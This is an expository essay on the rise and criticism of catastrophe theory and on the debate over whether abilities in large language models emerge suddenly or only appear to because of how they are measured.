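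Thom finished his book in 1966, but problems with the publisher delayed it until the end of 1972. In the meantime copies circulated privately, especially at Warwick. The wider public heard of the theory in 1974, after Zeeman lectured at the mathematicians' congress in Vancouver. In a September 1982 talk, *Exposé de René Thom au Colloque International de Cerisy*, Thom (2002) recalled that the press had often exaggerated. *Science News* (1974) ran a feature called *Catastrophe Theory* in October 1974, and *Newsweek* followed in January 1976. In *Scientific American* that April, Zeeman suggested that the theory could provide a mathematical language for the "inexact" sciences.

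Héctor Sussmann, a mathematician at Rutgers University, presented the first extended criticism to the Philosophy of Science Association. In *A Preliminary Critical Study*, Sussmann (1976) declared at the start his bias towards a "Popperian" view of science, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought that a scientific theory must rule something out. He therefore left aside Thom's own applied work, apart from one example. Because he was interested in the social sciences, he examined only politics, sociology and economics, and his references include Zeeman's papers on war, Gartree and stock exchanges. The choice was reasonable, but it meant that the debate began with the models that had the weakest support and hardly dealt with physics.

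Sussmann then wrote a long critique with his colleague Raphael Zahler, and by February 1977 a preprint was circulating widely. On April 2 *Science News* (1977) marked the theory's progress with *Catastrophe Theory: The First Decade*. Later that month the journalist Gina Kolata reported on the critics in *Science*, under the headline "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes". Zahler and Sussmann published an article in *Nature* later that year.

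*Nature* then printed a group of replies from Zeeman, his colleague Ian Stewart, the dynamical systems specialist John Guckenheimer, and the embryologist Ruth Bellairs with others. The physicist Michael Berry of the University of Bristol contributed *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977), and Thom sent a letter. Zahler answered for the critics in *Catastrophe theory reply* (1978).

Poston was especially angry about how the critics had quoted their opponents. In the notes to his 1978 paper, he wrote that the letters had exposed "many errors, misquotations etc." and that Zahler's reply contained some new ones. He gave the example of J. J. Kozak and C. J. Benham, who had modelled denaturation, the unfolding of a protein, as a catastrophe. According to Poston, Zahler and Sussmann attacked their first paper without knowing of two later ones, which had already dealt with every objection that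 did not rest on misrepresentation. Poston had written a textbook on the theory with Stewart and was hardly neutral, but his complaint about the protein work can be checked against dated papers. If he was right, the critics had been careless in the part of biology closest to physics, though that is no defence of the war model or the prison model.

Two mathematicians who knew the field well published assessments in 1978. Guckenheimer's article, "The Catastrophe Controversy", is one of two overviews that Rosser considers more balanced than the rest. Guckenheimer had pointed out a serious flaw in many applications in 1973, before the critics did, yet had written to *Nature* in support of the theory. Stephen Smale, a Fields Medalist like Thom, reviewed Zeeman's collected papers for the American Mathematical Society (Smale, 1978). He had been in close touch with Thom and Zeeman in the early 1970s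 and had encouraged the economist Hal Varian to study the theory. An online collection of quotations, *Steven Smale* (2025), attributes to him the remark that the theory is "more a philosophy than mathematics" and that it joins the study of dynamical systems to the study of singularities in an arbitrary way. The collection gives no source, so the remark may not come from the review.

By 1979 the quarrel was well enough known for someone to publish a satire of the critics under the names "Fussbudget and Snarler".

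### Beyond the theorem

Most of the general objections are that others took Thom to have proved more than he did. Zeeman's boldest sentence, that any abrupt effect of a continuous force "must be described by a catastrophe", is a clear example, even though he had just stated the theorem with its conditions.

A simple population model is enough to refute him. Let x be the size of an insect population, on a scale where 1 is the size at which the insects eat everything and leave no offspring, and suppose that next year's population is rx(1 − x). The largest value this formula can give is r/4. At r = 3.99 that is 0.9975, so a population between 0 and 1 stays in that range forever. At r = 4.01 it is 1.0025, and any population that comes within about 0.025 of one half will exceed 1 the next year and then die out, as almost every starting population eventually does. A small, smooth change in r has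 turned permanent survival into near-certain extinction, but none of Thom's seven forms describes this, because no resting state has disappeared. The formula has resting points at 0 and about 0.75, and both are unstable before and after the change.

Zeeman might have answered that he also recognized "generalized" catastrophes, which cover jumps between cycles and more complicated patterns, although he admitted nobody yet knew their rules. The sentence is true on that reading, but only because "catastrophe" now means any abrupt change. In 1982 Thom himself distinguished catastrophes, which people observe, from bifurcations, which are a mathematical concept, and he thought many authors confused the two. Observing a catastrophe in Thom's sense is no reason to expect a cusp.

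The missing potential is a more technical problem. A model with one state variable always has a potential, because adding up the rate of change along the line gives the height of the landscape. With two state variables, a potential exists only if each variable affects the other's rate of change equally. Foxes and rabbits don't meet this condition, because more rabbits make the foxes increase faster, while more foxes make the rabbits increase more slowly. Rosser names several economic models that do meet it, including Tönu Puu's work on regional trade. But the economist Yves Balasko concluded that catastrophe theory would have few proper uses in economics because most models lack a potential, and Rosser calls this a strong argument. Hans-Walter Lorenz replied that it may be enough to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as the system settles. Many models have one, but nobody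 can show this for a model that consists only of a drawing.

A better defence of the fold and the cusp does not depend on Thom's theorem. If a resting state loses its stability in one direction only, without starting to oscillate, mathematicians can reduce the system near that point to a single variable, and a system with one variable always has a potential. Folds therefore occur in many systems with no overall potential, including some models of predators and prey. The objection still defeats Zeeman's practice of drawing a whole surface for the behaviour of a dog or a nation, but it is much weaker against someone who has equations and finds a fold at one point.

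Thom had hoped for something far more general. He expected nearly all systems to be *structurally stable*, meaning that a slight change in a system's rules leaves the overall pattern of its movements the same. That would have kept the list of possible sudden changes manageable. Smale showed in the 1960s that this expectation fails in higher dimensions, and Thom later called the result a kind of catastrophe for his own view. In 1982 he still thought that a weaker definition would bring many cases back to the elementary list, though he admitted that this was partly an act of faith.

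Guckenheimer argued in 1973 that time cannot be a control variable, although many applications, including the later embryo model, used it as one. Thom answered in 1983 that an elementary catastrophe can sit inside a larger system that includes time, provided the larger system cuts across the catastrophe in a general way rather than merely grazing it. Thom's answer is mathematically sound, but Rosser observes that it would be very difficult to establish in practice. He concludes that models with time as an explicit variable are not really catastrophe theory.

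### Light in a coffee cup

The defenders' best example was the *caustic*, a bright line where reflected light rays concentrate. One often appears, as a curve with a sharp point, on the surface of a cup of coffee in sunlight. Caustics meet every condition that the social models fail.

Take a cup of radius 1, seen from above, with parallel light arriving from the left. A point on the coffee lies a distance X to the right of the centre and Y to one side of the centre line. A ray strikes the far wall at an angle θ from that line and goes on to the point, so the length of its path, apart from a constant, is

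cos θ + √((X − cos θ)² + (Y − sin θ)²).

By *Fermat's principle*, light follows those paths whose length does not change, to a first approximation, when the path shifts slightly. The path length therefore does the work of the potential, with θ as the state variable and X and Y as the controls, and each ray through the point corresponds to a level spot. Halfway between the centre and the wall, the θ² term vanishes. If s is the distance beyond that halfway point, the leading terms are

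constant − θ⁴/4 + 2sθ² − 2Yθ.

Flipping this upside down gives the cusp potential from the worked example, with b = 4s and a = −2Y. The boundary 27a² = 4b³ becomes 27Y² = 64s³. Three rays reach each point inside the boundary, and one reaches each point outside it. The boundary is bright because two rays merge there.

Anyone with a ruler can check this. In a cup 4 centimetres in radius, the tip of the curve should lie 2 centimetres from the wall. One millimetre from the tip towards the wall, the formula gives a width of 0.49 millimetres, against 0.51 for an exact calculation. At four millimetres, it gives 3.9 against 4.7. The error grows with distance from the tip because Thom's result is local. This was another of the general complaints against the applications. Physicists can calculate how far to trust the polynomial in optics, but Zeeman had no exact curve to compare with his surface for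 the dog.

Zeeman noted that, unlike the beam, light has no force holding it in a valley, because Fermat's principle applies equally to minima and maxima, and light takes all the available paths at once. The brightness in the cup therefore changes suddenly at the edge, but without hysteresis.

One could find the curve in the cup without catastrophe theory, but the theory explains which shapes survive small faults in the mirror. A slightly oval or dented cup still produces a sharp point, moved a little, whereas the slightest flaw breaks up a perfect point focus. Thom recalled that opticians had tried for three centuries to reduce such flaws in carefully centred instruments. He asked instead what a caustic looks like in general, and experimented with spherical mirrors at Strasbourg. He first treated the light as an arbitrary map from one plane to another, then realized that Fermat's principle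 restricts the possibilities. This led him to the elementary catastrophes in 1963 and 1964.

Thom proved that stationary caustics in three dimensions have only three kinds of special point. His classification is falsifiable, as Popper wanted, because a fourth kind that persisted when the experimenter tilted the mirror would contradict it. Zeeman reported in 1976 that Berry had used the umbilic forms to predict new results about caustics and fluid flow and had confirmed them by experiment. According to the talk notes *Chaos and Complexity Seminar*, the theory is useful in classical physics, or any subject governed by a minimization principle, because it helps to show what different models have in common.

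Sussmann and Zahler accepted that catastrophe theory could work in physics and engineering, where a model can be derived from known laws. Berry's results with light showed that the theory was useful, but they did not justify applying it to prisons, where there were no such laws.

### Predictions and prestige

Critics also complained that the qualitative models predicted very little and that the ones with numbers used spurious measurements. Together these criticisms would rule out any catastrophe model in social science, with or without numbers. Rosser accepts that most catastrophe models in economics were only qualitative, but he sees no reason in principle why a cusp should be harder to test than any other curved relationship. Later work on stock markets supports his view that the cusp can be tested, since some of the results went against it.

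Rosser also cites a practical use. In 1986 the ecologist Carl Walters used a fold model of predators and prey to study Great Lakes trout and find out how to take the largest yield without causing a collapse. Rosser says this refutes the widespread claim that the theory had no practical application. It does, if the claim is that there were no applications at all. But Walters could estimate the rates at which his fish ate and were eaten, and Isnard and Zeeman had much less to go on in modeling war.

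Catastrophe theory's applications also borrowed prestige from Thom's theorem, which is hard to prove and came from a Fields medalist. Zeeman told readers that the proof was too long and technical to present but that they could apply the results without it. He described his models of the brain as sometimes "disarmingly simple", and added that the powerful theory behind them "implicitly allows for the complexity of the underlying neural network".

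The theorem cannot support that much, because it applies to neurons only if they settle into the minima of a smooth function with few control parameters. Neither Thom nor Zeeman showed that they do, and the difficulty of proving the theorem is not evidence for it. Most applied models also used only the fold and the cusp, which Whitney had described by 1955. A cusp model of a dog's behavior uses a cubic equation, which needs the same justification as any other cubic equation. The critics erred too when they objected that important papers had first appeared in unrefereed conference proceedings, an argument that Rosser thinks looks petty in retrospect.

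### Thom's concession

Thom came to agree with much of the criticism. In a 1983 book he wrote that the main charge, that the models were inadequate in practice, was "in essence well founded". He had explained why at Cerisy the year before, saying that he and Zeeman had begun with no precise idea of what their tool could do or when it applied, and that some of the attacks of 1976 and 1977 were perfectly justified.

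Thom distinguished two ways of using the theory. One can start from known laws, separate the fast variables from the slow ones, and work out where the jumps occur. He thought nobody could object to this, but that catastrophe theory hardly appears in it, because the calculation is a special case of an older method, singular perturbation theory. Or one can start from the observed jumps and reconstruct the simplest dynamics that could have produced them, as Thom had done in his book and Zeeman had done for dogs and wars. Thom now said that this second way generally had no predictive power. Its models are fixed only up to a smooth change of coordinates, so one cannot derive thresholds from them without knowing how much that change can stretch them. He considered them no more predictive than a polynomial drawn through measured points, and added that mathematics cannot create laws where there are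 none. He thought Zeeman was perhaps more optimistic.

This was less of a retreat for Thom than it would have been for Zeeman. In his memoir *A New Way to apply Mathematics*, Deakin (2006), an Australian mathematician who organized Thom's 1976 visit to the country, explains that Thom wanted to classify more than to measure. Thom took his model from structuralism, an approach in linguistics and anthropology that studies the relations between the parts of a system. One of its successes was showing that marriage rules follow a few axioms, and that different societies correspond to different arrangements of the same algebra. Among the Kariera of north-western Australia, for example, a man of the Karimera clan has Burung children, and his sons' children are Karimera again. The axioms do not explain why the Kariera have their particular arrangement. Deakin calls such theories "descriptive rather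 than predictive".

Thom's wish to understand living things from their form alone led him into at least one clear mistake. He argued that explaining an embryo by its genetic code was like claiming to understand an unknown language after deciphering its alphabet. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, clashed with him and concluded that Thom did not understand how science works. Deakin sides with Crick, because form develops through genes switching one another on and off. Against Thom's analogy, he adds that scholars who deciphered the script of ancient Hittite recognized the language as Indo-European and could translate it. Deakin still thinks that biology and the social sciences have too many interacting variables for simple and accurate predictive models, so mathematicians will need something like Thom's programme. The evidence from biology is against so general a claim, since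 Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predicted the speed of a nerve impulse from separate measurements.

Thom went on defending the theory as a means of understanding, a position reflected in the title of his book of interviews, *To Predict is not to Explain* (Thom and Noël, 1991). In a passage reprinted in *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (2014), he says that creating a metaphor where there was nothing before is "already progress". Boutot (1993) made the same defence in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*. He granted that the practical results were limited but asked readers to judge the theory on its philosophical implications as well, as part of a science concerned more with understanding reality than with acting on it.

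A classification can give understanding without forecasting anything, but it has to exclude something. Thom's own examples do, since a society whose marriage rules broke the axioms would count against the anthropologists, and a fourth kind of point would count against the theory of caustics. But if a modeller can add a butterfly factor whenever a third mode of behaviour appears, the classification can fit any outcome. Zeeman had in any case asked for a stricter test. He ended his 1976 article by hoping that experimenters would test the models in the coming decade, and wrote that "only then can we judge the true worth of the method".

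### How far it fell, and what lasted

Rosser's survey lists twenty-odd applications of catastrophe theory in economics and the management of natural resources. About a dozen date from 1974 to 1979, about ten from 1980 to 1987, and none from later, although elsewhere in the paper he mentions three from the 1990s, one of them his own. He also reports that hardly any paper in a leading economics journal had referred to the theory in the decade before 2003. His list is selective, but it suggests that economists went on using the theory for about ten years after the attacks and then stopped. That is a slower end than the titles of some later accounts imply. *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory* (Szpiro 2006), for example, describes a short, brilliant rise in the 1970s and 1980s and a failure to meet expectations.

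The theory's reputation rose and fell less in mathematics than elsewhere. The study of singularities continued, and Vladimir Arnold and his colleagues extended the classification well beyond Thom's seven forms, although Arnold mocked the "mysticism" of some of Thom's pronouncements. Chaperon and Laudenbach (2022), who edited Thom's collected works, point out in *Opera omnia di Renè Thom* that Thom's way of dividing up the space of all smooth maps provided the framework for Victor Vassiliev's work on knots. They think the craze for catastrophe theory was delirious and its sudden end hardly better justified than a change of fashion. Bifurcation theory, which Henri Poincaré had founded in the nineteenth century and which covers cycles and chaos as well as folds, became the usual framework for studying sudden change.

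Ecologists and resource economists kept the folds of catastrophe theory but mostly dropped the name. Their reasons are easiest to see in a fishery. As the price of fish rises, boats go out more often, and the catch grows until the fishing starts to deplete the stock. Beyond that point a higher price brings a smaller sustainable catch, so the supply curve bends backwards. It can then cross the demand curve in three places, and the middle crossing is unstable. If demand rises, the crossing with plentiful stock and a low price may merge with the middle one and vanish, and the fishery moves to a scarce stock and a high price. Parzival Copes described this in 1970, and Colin Clark connected it with catastrophe theory in 1976. The state variable is the stock and the control is demand, and researchers can estimate both.

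Florian Wagener's 2003 study of a polluted lake used an idea from catastrophe theory without mentioning the theory. In his model, a community weighs the benefits of activities that pollute the lake against the value of clean water. At a certain level of pollution, known as a *Skiba point*, the best long-run plan switches from one that leads to a clean lake to one that leads to a dirty lake. Wagener found that a kind of cusp described in Thom's book guarantees that such a point exists. Rosser suspects that some authors avoid the term "catastrophe theory" for fear of being tainted by it, so counting the publications that use it would underestimate what survived. The encyclopedia debate *Does catastrophe theory represent a major development in mathematics* includes a similar defence, that the theory is dead only in a formal sense and flourishes under other names. Both sides in that debate distrust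 its use in the social sciences.

### The model of a fad

In the 1990s the science writer John Horgan grouped cybernetics, catastrophe theory, chaos theory and complexity theory as "the four C's". He presented catastrophe theory as the clearest case of an intellectual fad and expected chaos and complexity to go the same way. When the attacks began in 1977, Thom had already worried that his theory might share the fate of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, which had been fashionable after the Second World War.

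Horgan's comparison shows that enthusiasm for a mathematical idea can far exceed the evidence for it. It can't show that a later idea is wrong, because catastrophe models failed for particular reasons, such as the lack of a potential function or a control variable that nobody had measured. A critic of chaos theory would have to find equally specific faults. The comparison is also too harsh on catastrophe theory, since the same mathematics gave correct results about light.

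Rosser agrees that there was a bubble. He suggests that the political upheavals and the oil and food price shocks of the early 1970s made people receptive to a theory of sudden change. But he argues that the reaction went too far, and that scholars abandoned sound uses of the theory along with unsound ones. His best evidence is Zeeman's stock market model, which the critics faulted for dropping an assumption that economists themselves soon gave up. He notes that after the crash of 1987 many economists turned to chaos theory, which was then near its peak of popularity, and almost nobody returned to Zeeman's model, which he thinks is much better suited to a large crash.

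He is more persuasive about the stigma than about the remedy. He wants economists to treat catastrophe theory as an ordinary tool again. But he also says that other methods are preferable when time is a control variable, and that most of them don't need the strict assumptions that economic problems often fail to meet. An economist who followed this advice would use catastrophe theory only for models with a potential and a few controls, and the other methods could usually handle those too.

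## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow

Most economists had stopped using catastrophe theory by 1990, but the idea that smooth causes can have abrupt effects returned in research on artificial intelligence. In a 2022 essay, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, argued that AI systems often change in kind as they grow. He borrowed the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different." Steinhardt called any such change *emergence* and used *phase transition* only for the sharp ones, such as the chain reaction in a large enough mass of uranium.

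One of his examples was a slow change in the price of storage, which fell from over $100,000 a gigabyte in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990 and made it practical for computers to learn translation from millions of sentences. A faster example was translation by GPT-3, a *language model*, which is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 specifically to translate, but its larger versions could do so after seeing a few examples. The models' score on a standard measure of translation rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that a network learns.

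Steinhardt worried that developers might fail to foresee dangerous behaviour that no smaller system had shown. They mostly predict the next system by extending trends from earlier ones, which fails if growth brings new kinds of behaviour. He listed four past shifts, dated to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that they were becoming more frequent. He admitted that selection and recency had probably biased the list, and four remembered events are weak evidence that the rate was rising.

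Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. They conclude that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from small models' results, but this does not follow from the definition. Water at 90 degrees is not boiling, for example, though we can predict when it will boil. They also call the change a phase transition, meaning a dramatic and unforeseen change in behaviour rather than, as in physics, a mathematical singularity in an infinite system.

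The best-known curve from Wei and colleagues shows scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores were close to zero for GPT-3 models below 13 billion parameters and for Google's LaMDA models below 68 billion, and rose sharply above those sizes. The state variable is the test score and the control variable is the model's scale, which Wei and colleagues measured by the number of parameters or the amount of computation in training. Both have numerical values, whereas Zeeman had none for threat and cost. Wei and colleagues had no mechanism to explain the curve, and wrote that there were few compelling explanations.

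Experts could easily misjudge such curves, as they did with a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design or training was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion parameters, did better than guessing.

### Ten tokens in a row

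In 2023 the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Many tests give credit only if every token of the answer is correct. If an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability to the tenth power.

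| Accuracy per token | Average tokens correct out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

The middle column improves steadily, with smaller gains each time. The last column stays near zero and then rises sharply, although both describe the same models. A small test can also make an ability look absent. The weakest of these models would probably get nothing right on 100 questions, but it would get about ten right on 10,000.

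Schaeffer and colleagues connected this to model size through the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. They supposed that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N, as researchers often find for overall loss. The probability of a correct token is e to the power of minus the loss, so the chance of a fully correct answer of L tokens, A, satisfies

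−ln A = L × (N/c)^α,

where c is positive and α is negative. The length of the answer only multiplies the right-hand side. If the explanation is correct, −ln A should fall as a steady power of N, whatever the length.

We can try this on GPT-3's three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives accuracies of 1 per cent at about 6 billion parameters (OpenAI's published figure is 6.7 billion), 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The values of −ln A are 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. Between the first two models, −ln A falls as N to the power −0.91. Extending that trend to 175 billion predicts an accuracy of 79 per cent, close to the actual 80. The agreement is partly luck, because rounding in the two small scores allows any prediction from about 68 to 88 per cent. The formula also came after the data, like the curve in the Gartree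 study, and Schaeffer and colleagues admit that tokens are not really independent. Still, the result at 175 billion, a standard example of an unpredictable jump, lies close to a smooth curve through the two smaller models. The comparison included no model between 13 billion and 175 billion, so it cannot show whether accuracy jumped or rose gradually.

### Changing the measure

Schaeffer and colleagues made predictions before testing GPT-3 at four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they replaced accuracy with the number of tokens that would have to change to correct the answer, the same outputs improved smoothly as the models grew. When they kept accuracy but added more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as it should if the probabilities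 of getting each token right multiply.

They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Of its 39 preferred measures, at most five showed any possible emergent ability. In a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities appeared under just two measures. *Exact string match* gives a mark only for a perfect answer, and *multiple choice grade* gives one only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. With two options, a rise in that option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a fail into a pass, but the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

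The 92 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because its meaning depends on how often the tests used those two measures. Stronger evidence came from LaMDA, whose outputs were public. When Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

The score that BIG-Bench used to detect jumps is also flawed, because it uses model size only to put the models in order. It divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results by the typical change in score from one model to the next. If five models, from smallest to largest, score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 40 per cent, the typical change is 0.1 and the result is 400, whether the fifth model is twice as large as the fourth or a hundred times as large.

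Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that, with so many places to look for a jump, a few would probably appear by chance. With 220 tasks, about 40 measures for each and about ten families of model, there are some 88,000 combinations (they put the number at about a million). Anyone who tried several tension indices at Gartree faced the same problem. Schaeffer's group then produced jumps deliberately, using small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The networks improved smoothly with size, but when the group gave a mark only for getting several digits right in a row, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

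### When only the whole task counts

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the choice of measure explained the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was improving even in small models whose accuracy was flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks with no long answers, and partly because they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise. Schaeffer's team answered the first point by treating multiple choice as another kind of threshold. The second point partly stands. In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that the Schaeffer paper did not explain how to predict which measures will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and said that the abilities were "still unpredictable" in that sense.

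For safety, the all-or-nothing measure may be the right one. If an attack on a computer network needs ten correct steps, nine do not get the attacker in, so a defender cares about the last column of the table. But that column understates the danger if the attacker can keep trying, and the ability can become dangerous well before a plot of single attempts shows a jump. A model that succeeds 11 per cent of the time has a 68 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Even the weakest model in the table would have a 62 per cent chance over a thousand attempts.

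Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that bigger models perform better but that he knew of no evidence that they amount to more than the sum of their parts. This may ease the fear that larger models contain something wholly new, but gradual improvement gives no warning if a test records only success on the whole task. The practical lesson of Schaeffer's paper is to measure accuracy on each step. A developer who does this can predict a whole-task success rate of 60 per cent while the rate is still 1 per cent, provided that the steps are known and the errors are nearly independent. The paper is more careful than some accounts of it, since its limitations section allows that large models may have emergent abilities and claims only that some reported ones are mirages.

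### Training the same model two hundred times

Another kind of jump remains even when the measure of ability changes. Most plots of ability against size show one trained model at each size, but training starts from random parameters, and a different random start, or *seed*, can give a different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that could not.

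As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average rose more gradually. The share of seeds that succeeded also mostly rose gradually. To check whether measuring accuracy had created the split between failures and successes, Zhao and colleagues instead measured the largest loss on any single token, which varies continuously, and the split remained.

This can also make a plot of single models misleading. Suppose that the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10, 40, 70 and 95 per cent, and that a laboratory trains one model at each size. In 24 per cent of cases, the ability will first appear at the second size and remain at the larger ones. In 36 per cent it will first appear at the third size and remain at the fourth, and in 15 per cent it will appear only at the fourth. In another 21 per cent it will appear and then vanish at a larger size.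 The plots would suggest different thresholds, although the underlying chance of success changes smoothly.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model. Training large models dozens of times costs too much, so they made 80 versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters by randomly resetting its final attention layer and output layer, then trained each version further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some versions scored near zero because they could not follow the answer format, while others scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored at least 25 per cent every time. The jump therefore came largely from learning to answer in the right format. The loss on these questions also split into groups, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked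 distribution at the 0.1 per cent level.

Two peaks in data on dogs' behaviour could have come from a mixture of bold and timid dogs. The researchers in these experiments could tell they had a mixture of networks, because they trained every one and knew how it turned out. So two peaks across random seeds are evidence that networks either learn the skill or do not, but not that one network could move back and forth between two states.

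In the addition results, success on the longer sums still began abruptly. No network with one layer or one attention head managed them, but some networks succeeded as soon as they had three layers or two heads. (A layer is one stage of processing, and an attention head is a component that chooses which earlier tokens to use.) Zhao and colleagues regard this as the minimum capacity for the task. However, layers and heads come in whole numbers, so going from two layers to three is already a 50% increase, and no experiment of this design could show a more gradual start.

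Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for such sudden gains in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. Some small models never learned the task, but all ten did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. Each successful model learned it quite suddenly during training, and larger models did so earlier on average. When the researchers copied a set of attention patterns from just after that moment into the same model just before it, most of the ability appeared.

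If each run learns a skill at a random moment, and that moment tends to come earlier in larger models, the share of runs that have learned it by the end of training will rise gradually with model size. If the copied attention patterns had made no difference, attention would not have been the bottleneck and this account would have failed. The account explains jumps between individual models without assuming that language models change at a particular size. But it covers only a few simple tasks in models far smaller than GPT-3, so abilities like multi-step reasoning may arise differently.

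Recent surveys accept parts of both positions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth some jumps but that the split between seeds remains. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of measure explains only some reported cases, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in the internal workings of networks during single training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reasonably treats a claim as stronger if the jump survives changes of measure, test questions and prompt, and if interventions on the network reveal a mechanism.

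### Does the curve sharpen?

The physicist's test for a phase transition needs a control variable that is separate from the size of the system. For boiling, the control variable is temperature and the size is the number of molecules. In a plot of test scores against model size, model size is both the control variable and the size of the system, so it makes no sense to ask whether the curve sharpens as the system grows. The test needs another control variable, such as the share of training text that teaches a skill. One could plot the score against that share for models of several sizes and see whether the rise is steeper in larger models. Zhao and colleagues varied both quantities for Qwen and found that the larger model needed a smaller share. This shifts the curve, but they did not test whether the curve also steepens.

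Krakauer and colleagues raise the related objection that temperature is one number, whereas "scale" can refer to an enormous body of interdependent text, the network's parameters, or both. Wei and colleagues conceded much of this. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but used similar computation. PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. An ability therefore has no fixed threshold in parameters comparable to the freezing or boiling point of water.

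Model size also differs from the load on a beam because developers usually train each size from scratch, so a large model does not inherit the state of a small one. No model stays in an old valley as size increases until that valley disappears, so there is no hysteresis to look for. A jump in ability between sizes may be real, but it is not a catastrophe in Thom's sense.

Several studies nevertheless claim that transitions occur as models grow. In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, Sun and Haghighat (2025) treated the tokens of a text as interacting magnets. They had six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, write 1,024 tokens at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. They then calculated an "energy" from the vectors that represent the tokens. At a temperature of about 1.2, text from all six models turned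 to nonsense. Above that temperature, the energy fell again in the three smaller models but not in the three larger ones, and Sun and Haghighat placed a second transition at about 7 billion parameters.

Temperature is a proper control variable here, since anyone can raise or lower it. But in this analogy each token is a magnet, so the size of the system is the length of the text, which was always 1,024 tokens. Testing several lengths would have shown whether the change at temperature 1.2 sharpened as the text grew longer. The second claim rests on six models and a difference in energy between two temperatures. If that difference shrank gradually as models grew, it would also pass through zero somewhere. Sun and Haghighat also infer that large models are aware of writing nonsense, but nothing in the calculation measures awareness.

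Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, used a single model size. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, using five seeds, and reported a transition between steps 230 and 250 of training. They cut its output into windows of 21 words, counted the correctly spelled and misspelled words in each, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio is 1 for a *Poisson* process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. The ratio for correct words started near 1 and fell, while the ratio for misspelled words started low and rose towards 1. Hong and Hong took this as a sign that the model had reorganised itself.

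The same exchange can arise without a transition. If each word in a 21-word window is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the count of correct words has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − p. For misspelled words the ratio is p. As a model slowly learns to spell, p rises from near 0 to near 1 and the two ratios swap places. This does not explain the brief peaks that Hong and Hong saw around step 250, or the rise in the average length of correct words from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. Both may reflect a real change during training. Hong and Hong left the test for sharpening, and the use of other model sizes, to future work.

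Other papers from January 2026 go no further on this point. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that the internal representations of legal reasoning lose 45 per cent of their dimensions between models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, while those of mathematical reasoning do not. That contrast is interesting, but the change may be gradual, since the two sizes are almost nine times apart. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) gives the correct formula, which predicts that curves from models of different sizes will coincide once their axes are rescaled, but offers it as a hypothesis. Its five models, from 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, also come from several developers, so they differ in more than size. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) describes its results as consistent with a phase transition and its range of models as too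 narrow to settle the matter.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) applied this test to neural networks that learn a type of arithmetic, treating the size of the arithmetic problem as the size of the system. It argued that claims of a phase transition should not rest on "sharp curves alone".

| Work | What varied | Model sizes | Test for sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
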